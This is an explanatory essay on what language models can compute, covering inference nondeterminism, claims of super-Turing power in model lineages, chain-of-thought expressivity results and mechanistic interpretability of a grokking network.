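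The order of addition can change with the number of other users, because a server handles several people's requests together as a batch and the software divides up the work according to its size. When there are many requests, each part of the chip can add up a whole sum. When there are few, this would leave some parts idle, so the software may split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and then add the five results. A person who sends the same prompt at a busy time and at a quiet time can therefore get slightly different scores for the same tokens.

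Such differences usually have no effect, because the top token scores much higher than the rest. If two tokens have almost the same score, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. Later forward passes then take different text as input, and the two answers diverge.

He and his colleagues measured how often this happens. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When they replaced the routines that do the sums with versions that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 answers were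 identical.

A model on a busy server can give different outputs even when the text, the weights and the random numbers are held constant, but only because the output also depends on the other requests sent to the server, which the individual user can't see. Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server gives the same results whenever it gets exactly the same set of requests.

The type of hardware can also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Results varied quite a lot with BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant digits, but hardly at all with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven. Reasoning models varied more than others, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different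 chain of thought and sometimes a different final answer.

### Could the variation be useful?

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue that this variation may be one of the reasons language models work so well. They come from artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in computers and robots.

Karelin and colleagues argue that if a system's starting conditions and laws fix everything it does, nothing is left for meaning to influence, but indeterminism would leave some room. They also argue that nothing is at stake for an ordinary program, because anyone can stop, copy and restart it without loss, whereas a living thing has to keep itself going. In "mortal" computation, a program is so closely bound to its hardware that it cannot outlive it, and they suggest that a model whose runs nobody can repeat has a little of this mortality. They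 connect unpredictability with open-endedness too, meaning the capacity of a system such as biological evolution to keep producing new things without limit. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) takes a similar view, calling variability "the heartbeat" of artificial cognition in its subtitle.

Karelin and colleagues propose a way to test the idea. They write that randomness has no constructive role if people can remove it without affecting what the system does. They also say that randomness alone is not enough, and that the system has to make good use of it.

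The variation from rounding seems to do badly on this test. With the order of addition fixed, the Qwen model still wrote its account of Feynman. Thinking Machines Lab did not check whether the model had become worse at anything, so this is not strong evidence. Its reinforcement learning experiment is more informative. In such training, one piece of software writes the answers and another adjusts the weights. Both calculate the model's probabilities, but they round differently and so get slightly different results. When the researchers left this mismatch alone, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when they made the two calculations identical to the last bit, and also when they used a mathematical correction for the mismatch. In this case, at least, the rounding noise was something to remove or compensate for.

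Randomness in the choice of tokens is more useful. R1-Zero's training, for instance, depended on differences among the answers to each question. But a seeded random number generator can produce these differences, and a developer who saved the seeds and fixed the order of addition could repeat the training run. Karelin and colleagues' argument about mortality requires runs that can't be repeated, and nothing in R1-Zero's training shows that being unrepeatable helps.

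Karelin and colleagues also suggest that complete determinism might not be practical for the most advanced models. Early fixes were slow. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch by 56 per cent. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes routines for training and use that give identical bits wherever a request sits in its batch, with little loss of speed. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable answers by controlling batch size, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than the earlier method. *Vosti* (2026) verifies, under stated assumptions, that a request gets the same answer however the server schedules it.

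Even a system that nobody could make repeatable would not be doing anything uncomputable. A finite calculation can be rounded in only a finite number of ways, and a Turing machine could work through each of them. A failure to repeat could show at most that the prompt and the weights don't determine the output.

### Weights with infinitely many digits

Limited precision causes these problems, but it also limits a neural network to what a Turing machine can compute. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks that feed their results back into themselves and calculate with perfect precision. They showed that these networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can if their weights are ratios of whole numbers, and more if the weights can be any real numbers, including those with endless digits and no pattern.

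The extra power comes from what a single weight can store. If all possible programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the nth decimal digit of a weight can be 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. If only programs 2 and 3 out of the first four stop, the weight begins 0.0110. The network multiplies it by 10 and gets 0.110..., so the first digit is 0. It multiplies by 10 again and gets 1.10..., so the second digit is 1. It then subtracts the 1 and continues until it reaches the digit for the program in question. No ordinary program can work out for every n whether program n stops, which is known as the halting problem.

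But the network doesn't solve the halting problem either. It reads the answer from a number whose digits already contain it, and no program can produce those digits.

Real hardware cannot store such a weight. A 16-bit weight can take at most 65,536 values. The largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights at 16 bits each, could store 8.64 trillion yes-or-no answers if it stored nothing else, and a Turing machine can hold the same list in its rule table. Hardware that used continuous voltages instead of digits could not store it either. Reading the 50th binary digit of a voltage requires an accuracy of about one part in a quadrillion, and each further digit doubles the accuracy needed. Electrical noise would hide the digits long before the 50th.

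Other proposals for "hypercomputation", meaning computation beyond Turing machines, need equally exotic equipment. One is a machine that takes a second for its first step, half a second for the next, and a quarter for the one after, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. Whether the Church-Turing thesis rules out such machines is disputed. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* (2025) reports that the philosopher Jack Copeland and others take the thesis to cover only what human beings can compute. It regards this as a reinterpretation meant to keep the thesis from being false if machines could compute more. If Copeland is right, the thesis does not rule out a machine that computes more, but someone would still have to find one. The chips in a data centre do a finite number of steps on numbers with a finite number of digits.

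### Is a conversation more than a calculation?

Turing's machine gets its whole input at the start, works on it, and stops with a result. In a conversation, the full input doesn't exist when the program starts, because the user's second question depends on the first answer.

The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued from the 1990s on that this makes interactive systems more powerful than algorithms. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2000) quote him as accepting Church's thesis in a narrow sense, but holding that the link between computing and Turing machines breaks down once computing includes interaction. *Modelling interactive computing systems*, a survey of such theories, describes the view he developed with Dina Goldin and Scott Smolka as a new "non-algorithmic" paradigm. It also covers researchers who took a more conservative approach, extending the Turing machine to exchange messages with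 its surroundings.

Wegner is right that a function from one input to one output is a poor description of a long conversation, but that isn't enough to establish his claim. Each time the user sends a message, the loop takes the conversation so far and calculates a reply. An ordinary algorithm can do this at every turn, even if nobody knows what the user will type next. A chess program also waits for its opponent's moves, and it would be strange to call it non-algorithmic for that reason.

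A user might type in something uncomputable, such as an endless series of Geiger counter readings, and the model might repeat each one. No program could produce the complete record of that conversation by itself, but the model's program would only have copied its input. Likewise, an agent that reads web pages and emails calculates the next token in the same way, however unpredictable its surroundings are.

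In *Beyond the Turing Limit* (2001), Wiedermann and van Leeuwen took a position between Wegner and his critics. They concluded that interaction alone does not let a system exceed the limits of a Turing machine, but that a system might exceed them if its program also changed over time in ways no fixed rule determined.

Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic object to another part of Turing's set-up, the requirement that the machine stop before its result counts. An operating system, for example, gives useful results only while it is running. They describe machines that take the same steps as Turing machines but can keep working after giving an answer. Such a machine can deal with the halting problem in a limited sense. It displays "runs for ever", starts running a program, and changes the display to "stops" if the program stops. The display is eventually right for every program, but a user who sees "runs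 for ever" can never tell whether that answer is final. Any laptop can run this procedure, so the extra power comes from a more generous rule about what counts as an answer. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic themselves call this procedure an algorithm, of a kind they name "super-recursive".

### Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's theorem

*Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* contains the most developed formal argument that language models go beyond algorithms. In it, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen apply their idea about changing programs to language models. They start with a result that suggests the opposite.

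Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that a trained model whose weights no longer change has the same power as a finite-state transducer. This machine has a fixed number of internal states and a table that specifies, for each state and input symbol, what to write and which state to enter next. It has no tape for storing intermediate results. A transducer that adds two binary numbers from right to left needs only two states, one for when there is a 1 to carry and one for when there isn't. A language model has a fixed size, limited precision and a limit on how much text it can take in, so it too can be in only a finite number of states. The table for a real model would be finite but impossibly large. They also argue that for any transducer and any maximum input length, some language model could imitate the transducer.

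This makes a single model less powerful than a Turing machine, which has unlimited tape, although that changes if the model can write and reread unlimited notes. It also means that, with greedy decoding and a fixed limit on input length, a model that never stopped writing would eventually receive exactly the same input again and then repeat itself forever.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen then turn from single models to what they call lineages. A lineage is an endless series of models, each of which replaces the one before and inherits its accumulated knowledge. A model could be replaced when it runs out of memory or when better technology arrives. GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors look like the start of such a series. Verbaan, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2004) had already worked out the general idea for much simpler machines in *Lineages of Automata*.

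They compare lineages with Turing machines that receive advice. Advice is an extra string of symbols that the machine gets along with its input, and it depends only on the input's length. All inputs of ten symbols get the same advice, but inputs of eleven symbols may get different advice. Advice is so powerful because the definition puts no condition on where it comes from.

With one bit of advice for each input length, a machine can solve a problem that no ordinary Turing machine can. For inputs of length n, let the bit be 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The machine copies this bit as its answer, so given a row of three strokes, it outputs whether program 3 stops. These are the same bits that filled the infinitely precise weight, and here too the machine only looks up bits it was given.

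Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that lineages of language models and interactive Turing machines with advice can imitate each other. To imitate a lineage, the machine receives a complete description of each model, in order, as a piece of advice. To imitate the machine, one builds a new model whenever the machine gets new advice or needs more memory, and stores the advice in the vectors that represent the model's tokens. They only outline these proofs, and call the paper "pre-formal".

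Machines with advice can do more than machines without it, so Wiedermann and van Leeuwen credit lineages with "super-Turing" power. They conclude that if knowledge is what computations generate, then "knowledge generation is a non-algorithmic process" that classical Turing machines cannot perform. As an alternative, they suggest changing the definition of "computable" to include machines with advice, which would make knowledge generation computable. Whether it counts as computable therefore depends largely on which definition is used. They claim only that Turing machines without advice cannot imitate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems.

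### What retraining can add

The equivalence between lineages and advice seems sound as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define lineages, but their definition allows any endless series of models. Some of these series are uncomputable, just as some real numbers are, but it doesn't follow that the series OpenAI or DeepSeek is producing is one of them. Imagine an endless series of telephone directories in which the last page of the nth directory states whether program n stops. Together, the directories would contain the correct answer for every n, which no Turing machine can compute. By the same argument, printing telephone directories would therefore be a non-algorithmic process too. The extra power comes from allowing an arbitrary series, not from anything language models can do.

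A real model gets its weights from a training program, which works on stored text and usually takes its random numbers from a seeded generator. Suppose that every model in a lineage were trained this way, and that a program could also produce the training text and decide when to start each round. Then one longer program could compute what the 50th model would reply to a question. It would train each model in turn, using earlier models to help train later ones if necessary, and then run the 50th on the question. This would be very slow, but it would be an ordinary algorithm. A Turing machine could work out all the advice for itself, so receiving the advice would not let it compute anything more.

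Wiedermann's earlier work supports this. He studied simple machines that algorithmically generate modified copies of themselves, and found that lineages of these machines have the power of interactive Turing machines without advice. His machines could make arbitrary choices, but *Deterministic Autopoietic Automata* (Fürer, 2009) showed that the results still hold when each step is determined by the one before.

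The same reasoning applies to a model that keeps learning while people use it. Its weights change after every conversation, so no fixed list of weights describes it, but the rule for changing them stays the same. A single program that contains the loop and the rule, and takes the conversations as input, describes the model completely.

Anything uncomputable in a lineage would therefore have to come from outside the programs. Outside influences include the new text people write, engineers' changes to the architecture, and a company's decision to hold back a model because of its safety tests. Random events also affect what people write, and an endless series of models trained on that text could well be uncomputable in the way that an endless record of Geiger counter clicks is. But for the lineage to answer questions that no program can answer, someone outside it would have to know the answers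 reliably. For example, they would have to know, for every n, whether program n stops. Whether mathematicians have such insight is a question about people, and if they do, those answers would be their discoveries, passed on through the lineage.

It is also hard to see how anyone could tell that a lineage had received such help. Any record of its answers would be finite, and a Turing machine can store any finite record. The right answers for the first million programs, for example, would fit in a 125-kilobyte file. Checking the answers would be difficult too. People can confirm that a program stops by running it for long enough, but to confirm that it runs for ever they need a proof, and no single method supplies one in every case.

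Cooper thinks something similar may be true of nature as a whole. He suggests that a theorem, not yet proved, may explain why no accessible procedure can verify that something in nature is uncomputable, but he does not conclude that nature is computable. The American logician Martin Davis held that the success of general-purpose computers makes any more general form of computation extremely doubtful, which Cooper dismisses as a defensive reaction. Cooper is right that a lack of detectable cases does not prove there are none. But the same difficulty faces anyone who uses the achievements of language models as evidence of super-Turing power. They would need a physical theory that predicted uncomputable quantities and explained how they got into a model's training. Cooper mentions the logician Georg Kreisel's proposal that colliding bodies might carry out an uncomputable calculation, but nobody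 has proved that they do.

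## What do written steps add to what a model can compute?

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen ranked a single language model below a Turing machine because the model has no unlimited tape. A chain of thought works a little like a tape, since the model can reread what it has written on every later forward pass. Theorists have worked out how much this adds by comparing transformers that answer immediately with transformers that can first write a given number of tokens. The gain is large, but a Turing machine can still compute anything these transformers can.

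### The limit on a single forward pass

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. A model with 50 layers can therefore carry out about 50 stages of computation in sequence. A longer question gives every layer more tokens to process, but it doesn't add stages, because each layer processes all the tokens at once.

Computer scientists compare the forward pass with a logic circuit, a network of simple gates, to find out which problems fit into so few stages. An AND gate gives 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of these gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however long the input is. A gate can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow with the length of the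 input, but no faster than some fixed power of it.

TC0 includes problems that depend on counting. Suppose a row of 1,000 digits records presses of a lamp's button, with 1 for a press and 0 for no press. The lamp was off at the start and each press switches it, so it is on if the number of presses is odd. The circuit's first stage uses 1,000 majority gates, with extra 1s or 0s among their inputs so that one gate tests for at least one press, the next for at least two, and so on. The next few stages find the exact number (it is seven if there were at least seven presses but not at least eight) and check whether it is odd. A row of a million digits needs a million gates in the first stage but no extra stages.

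Researchers have proved that one forward pass of a transformer also fits into TC0. They build a small logic circuit for each piece of the arithmetic and connect the circuits in layer order, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed number of stages. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these results and their conditions. The proofs usually require that the number of bits per calculated value grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. With a fixed number of bits, a pass falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. No single transformer of this kind can tell, for texts of every length, whether there are more a's than b's.

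### Keeping track of five cups

In one problem, five cups, A to E, stand in a row and are rearranged by a list of swaps, such as "swap the cups in positions 1 and 2". The task is to find the cups' final order. The order of the swaps matters, so counting how many there are of each kind is not enough. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives B C A D E, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E.

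Combining swaps in pairs is faster than going through the list one swap at a time. Two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement that doesn't depend on where the cups are, so one can combine all the neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds, and a list of a million takes 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a model that used this method would still run out of layers on a long enough list.

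Methods with a fixed number of rounds exist for four cups, but nobody has found one for five, and most experts believe that there is none. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a 1986 result by David Barrington, who showed that problems like the five-cup one are among the hardest in a class called NC1. In NC1, the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input length, but each gate has at most two inputs. If the five-cup problem could be solved in a fixed number of rounds, so could every problem in NC1.

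The belief that the five-cup problem lies outside TC0 is still unproved. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even shown that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input length.

The problem becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Five cups can stand in 120 ways, so a vocabulary could have one token for each. Starting from A B C D E, a list of four swaps leads to these four tokens:

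| Swap in the input | Token the model writes |
|---|---|
| positions 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| positions 2 and 5 | BECDA |
| positions 1 and 3 | CEBDA |
| positions 3 and 5 | CEADB |

To write the third token, the model needs only the second token and the third swap. There are 10 possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every case. A thousand swaps take a thousand forward passes, each as simple as the first.

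In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a version of this problem. If each move is a single swap, a model that cannot follow the cups can still rule out half of the 120 arrangements by tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The researchers removed this help by using moves that each amount to an even number of swaps, which leaves 60 possible arrangements and a 1.7 per cent chance of guessing the right one.

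Four-layer transformers that wrote out every arrangement were always right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. Other transformers, which learned to answer without a chain, could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, so each doubling of the layers raised the limit almost fourfold. These figures fit the idea that depth limits what a model can compute in a single pass, but experiments on lists of limited length cannot settle the conjecture about TC0.

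### How the gain depends on the number of steps

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it may write depends on the input length, n. The middle column shows the order of magnitude of that number for a 1,000-token input.

| Tokens written | If n = 1,000 | What transformers can solve |
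|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 |
| Logarithmic | 10 | At most the problems that need working memory proportional to the logarithm of n |
| Linear | 1,000 | Every problem for a finite-state machine, including the cups, and some others |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 for n² | With all powers of n allowed, exactly P |

A logarithmic number of written steps adds little or nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether that many steps could take it slightly beyond TC0, but Kolaitis and Sengupta now list a tighter result that keeps it within TC0. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise found that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits stays in AC0 with logarithmically many steps.

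A linear number of written steps is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do by reading the input once and changing state at each symbol. The cups are such a task, with 120 states. A quadratic number of steps is enough to determine whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two given places, which a single pass probably cannot do for networks of every size. A linear number of steps cannot solve a problem that requires more than a linear amount of memory.

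The exact result for polynomial chains comes from two bounds. Leaving out some slowly growing factors, for a chain of t tokens, where t is at least n, they are

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the class that a transformer can solve by writing about t tokens. A ⊆ B means that every problem in A is also in B.

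The left-hand bound holds because a transformer can simulate a Turing machine with one token per step. The right-hand bound holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer. For each new token, the Turing machine goes through all the earlier tokens, calculates each one's attention weight, and adds up the weighted results. With n + t tokens, this takes at most (n + t)² rounds of arithmetic. If t grows as n², the Turing machine's time grows roughly as n⁴, which is still polynomial. Transformers with polynomially long chains can therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

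### A Turing machine written out in tokens

A Turing machine can change any square on its tape, but a transformer can't change tokens it has already written. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the transformer write a log of the changes instead of the whole tape. Each token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction its head moves.

Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the left end in a state called "seek" and moves right until it finds a blank square. It then turns back in a state called "carry", changes each 1 to 0, and stops when it has changed a 0 to 1. If the tape holds 011, which is 3, the log looks like this:

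| Token | Square | Symbol read | Content of the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | seek, 0, right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | seek, 1, right |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 4 | blank | carry, blank, left |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | stop, 1, stay |

The tape now holds 100, which is 4 in binary. Only the last column is in the chain of thought, so the transformer has to compute the other two. Before it writes token 6, it adds up the head movements so far, three to the right and two to the left. The head started on square 1, so it is now on square 2. The transformer then looks up the most recent token for that square, token 2, which records that the machine wrote a 1 there. In the state "carry", the machine replaces a 1 with a 0 and moves left. If the head had never been on the square before, the transformer would look up the symbol in the input.

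The first part of this is awkward because attention calculates averages rather than sums. A head position of 2 comes out as 2/4 = 0.5 at the fourth token but 2/10 = 0.2 at the tenth, so the transformer can't compare them directly. Merrill and Sabharwal pair each value with 1 divided by the token's number, which gives (0.5, 0.25) and (0.2, 0.1). In both pairs the first number is twice the second, so the pairs become identical when the transformer rescales them to a standard length. Transformers already contain a similar rescaling step, though the proof needs a slightly more flexible version.

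The proof also assumes "saturated" attention, which divides its weight equally among the top-scoring tokens and ignores the rest, whereas the softmax attention in real models gives some weight to every token. Unlike real models, it also needs more bits per number as the chain gets longer.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar theorem for softmax attention with heavily rounded numbers, but the number of layers and the size of the vectors have to grow with the logarithm of the longest run the transformer must handle. Their transformers record the same three things for each step of the machine. At regular intervals they also write the head's position in binary, so later passes have only a few movements to add up. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that the common 16-bit format BF16 is precise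 enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

They also wrote software that turns a Turing machine's rule table into transformer weights, and tested the results on random machines. These weights clearly contain an algorithm, because the software translated it into them.

Other assumptions give very different results. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied an older design, in which one part of the network reads the input and another writes the output. They assumed a fixed number of bits and left out positional encodings, the numbers that mark each token's position. This transformer can check whether a text contains exactly five a's, but its output can't depend on the order of the input, so it couldn't follow even two swaps of the cups. If it never stops writing, its output eventually repeats in a loop, with no token appearing more than once per round.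 Long chains therefore help only if the transformer can tell where tokens are in them.

If the chain of thought can be any length, some transformers can simulate every Turing machine. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 proof of this for transformers with softmax attention and logarithmic precision. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that the number of tokens required in this proof grows exponentially with the number of steps the Turing machine takes.

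### A universal machine run by an existing model

All of these proofs construct suitable weights. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) instead used Google's already trained Gemini 1.5 Pro and changed only its prompt.

They translated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system, a kind of machine that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols. At each step, it looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, adds the result to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is "abc" and the rule for "ab" gives "d", the next string is "bcd". The resulting Lag system has 262 symbols and 2,027 rules.

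The prompt contained the complete table of rules, followed by two symbols from the string. Gemini replied with one or two new symbols. A simple loop added these to the end of the string, then moved on by one symbol. After some experimentation, the researchers found a single prompt with which Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly at temperature 0. Their proof relies on testing each rule separately rather than on a long run of the machine.

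Checking the rules separately is enough if Gemini always gives the same reply to the same prompt, since each reply depends only on the rules and two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues fixed the random seeds for this reason. But rounding can make a busy server's answers vary even at temperature 0, and the construction needs every reply to be correct. By the formula in their proof, moving the universal machine's head one square to the right takes 980,400 calls to the model for a string of 100 symbols. If one call in a million went wrong, only about 38 per cent of such moves would succeed.

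Gemini reads only two symbols at a time and the loop keeps the string, so one could also object that the memory is outside the model. In ordinary use, a new token goes directly after the text the model has just read, whereas here it goes at the end of a string that may be much longer. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as a natural extension of how language models write, and the loop only copies symbols and moves along the string.

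We can infer little about Gemini's sophistication from this result, because Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the same loop would make a 4-gram model universal too. A 4-gram model looks up the previous three words in a table to predict the next one. Any system that can apply a couple of thousand simple rules without mistakes would work, as long as something else stores the string. Gemini was also following explicit rules that people had put in its prompt, so this is a poor example of non-algorithmic behaviour.

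### What the extra steps explain

For problems like the cups, the theorems can explain why a model fails when it answers at once but succeeds after writing steps. The written steps give it more computation, so it need not have gained a new kind of ability. All the problems in TC0 and in P have ordinary algorithms. Even an unlimited chain doesn't let the model compute anything uncomputable, because a Turing machine can carry out the whole loop that writes the chain.

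A result by Li and colleagues looks like an exception. They proved that a transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can. When the number of tokens is polynomial in the input length, the solvable problems form the class P/poly, which contains all of P and some uncomputable problems. As with Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's lineages of models, the uncomputable problems are included because the theorem allows a different transformer for each input length and does not require an algorithm to produce the series. A single model's chain of thought cannot solve uncomputable problems this way.

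The depth limit does not explain every gain from written steps. The cafeteria problem needs one subtraction and one addition, and a model with dozens of layers has more than enough for both. The TC0 limit is about solving a problem for inputs of every length, and for any single length some transformer could store all the answers in a table. A model that gets the cafeteria problem wrong therefore has enough depth but uses it poorly. Prystawski and colleagues' account fits this case better, because writing out the intermediate result, 3, lets the model combine two calculations it has already learned to do reliably.

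### What training finds and how much a model can hold

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal say this about their own constructions, and He and colleagues' experiments give an example. One of their problems also has 60 possible results, but some transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve it in a single pass for lists of any length. Their four-layer transformers did not learn that solution. Without a chain of thought, they were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128 moves.

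In the original problem, transformers that recorded arrangements only at regular intervals did no better than guessing. The depth limit cannot explain this, at least for short intervals, because recording every second arrangement requires combining only two moves per pass, and four-layer transformers had combined about 30 without any chain.

Large models not trained specifically for the task also do badly. He and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights by describing the problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right 62 per cent of the time after four rotations and 29 per cent after eight. No model exceeded 7.5 per cent on longer series.

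Without a chain of thought, no Qwen3 model got more than 3 per cent right, even with four rotations. He et al. see this as agreeing with their theory. But the models did equally badly on two easier problems in TC0, so something other than the depth limit must have held them back. They may have had trouble using the long list of rotations in the prompt.

Real models also have a limited context window, the maximum length of text they can process at once (Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example). No real model can therefore simulate every Turing machine by itself. Neither can a laptop, because its memory is fixed, but people still find it useful to think of one as a general-purpose computer.

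Summaries can let a transformer carry out calculations too long to fit in its context window. In a second construction by Brösamle and Eckstein, the transformer periodically writes down the current contents of the tape and continues from that summary alone. The window then needs to hold only as much text as the machine's memory requires, however long the calculation lasts.

They tested this on Sudoku by training small transformers to imitate a standard search that fills in a digit, follows the consequences and goes back when it reaches a contradiction. A six-layer transformer without summaries did poorly on puzzles that needed long chains. Adding two layers fixed this, as their theorem had suggested, but using 32-bit numbers made hardly any difference. A 12-layer transformer with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries, solved 92 of the 100 hardest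 test puzzles, each of which needs between one and nine million tokens.

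## What procedures do models carry out internally?

Brösamle and Eckstein's transformers contain an algorithm because software translated one into their weights. An ordinary language model gets its weights from training, so researchers have to look for a procedure and test whether the model uses it. The results of these tests bear most directly on the sense of "non-algorithmic" in which no compact method produces the behaviour.

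### How to test for a procedure

The simplest tool is a probe, a small separate program trained to read a fact, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's internal activity. Kendiukhov (2025) warns in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The model may not use it, and a powerful probe may have computed the answer itself.

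Researchers therefore also intervene in the calculation. In activation patching, they copy activity from one run into another:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome".
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one component's output with the recording from the first.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "Paris".

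To test a component of a model, researchers copy its output from a run on one prompt into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. If it does, the component carries information that affects the answer. The component may be an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately using thousands of simple units called neurons. In the reverse test, ablation, researchers replace a component's output with zero or an average and check whether the model still gives the right answer.

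A circuit is a set of components and connections that keeps the behaviour going when researchers ablate everything else. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, give the usual measure of how well it does so, called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the scores of the right answer and a chosen wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with no part of the circuit working. If the gaps are 6 for G, 5 for C and 1 for ∅, the faithfulness is (5 − 1)/(6 − 1) = 0.8, roughly the minimum that researchers accept.

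A faithful circuit shows which parts of a model matter, but it could still be hard to understand. To claim that the model follows a particular method, researchers also have to state the method and predict what each intervention will do.

### A network that adds by turning a dial

The clearest success comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 7 = 4 on a 12-hour clock. In their task, numbers wrapped round at 113, and the network received each number as an arbitrary symbol that did not indicate its size.

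The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the network was adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. Their sum is 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4.

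A network has no dial to turn, but it can store each angle as a cosine and a sine. For 9 these are 0 and −1, and for 7 they are about −0.87 and −0.5. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 120°. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

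With only one dial, the neighbouring answers 3 and 5 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close to 1. A second dial that moves five times as far for each hour, 150° instead of 30°, separates them:

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
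| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

On a 113-hour clock, neighbours are much closer together, and the network used five dials.

Some of the evidence for this method comes from interventions on the network. Its error grew sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five dials' frequencies from the final scores, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed simple formulas in sines and cosines, and replacing those neurons with the formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

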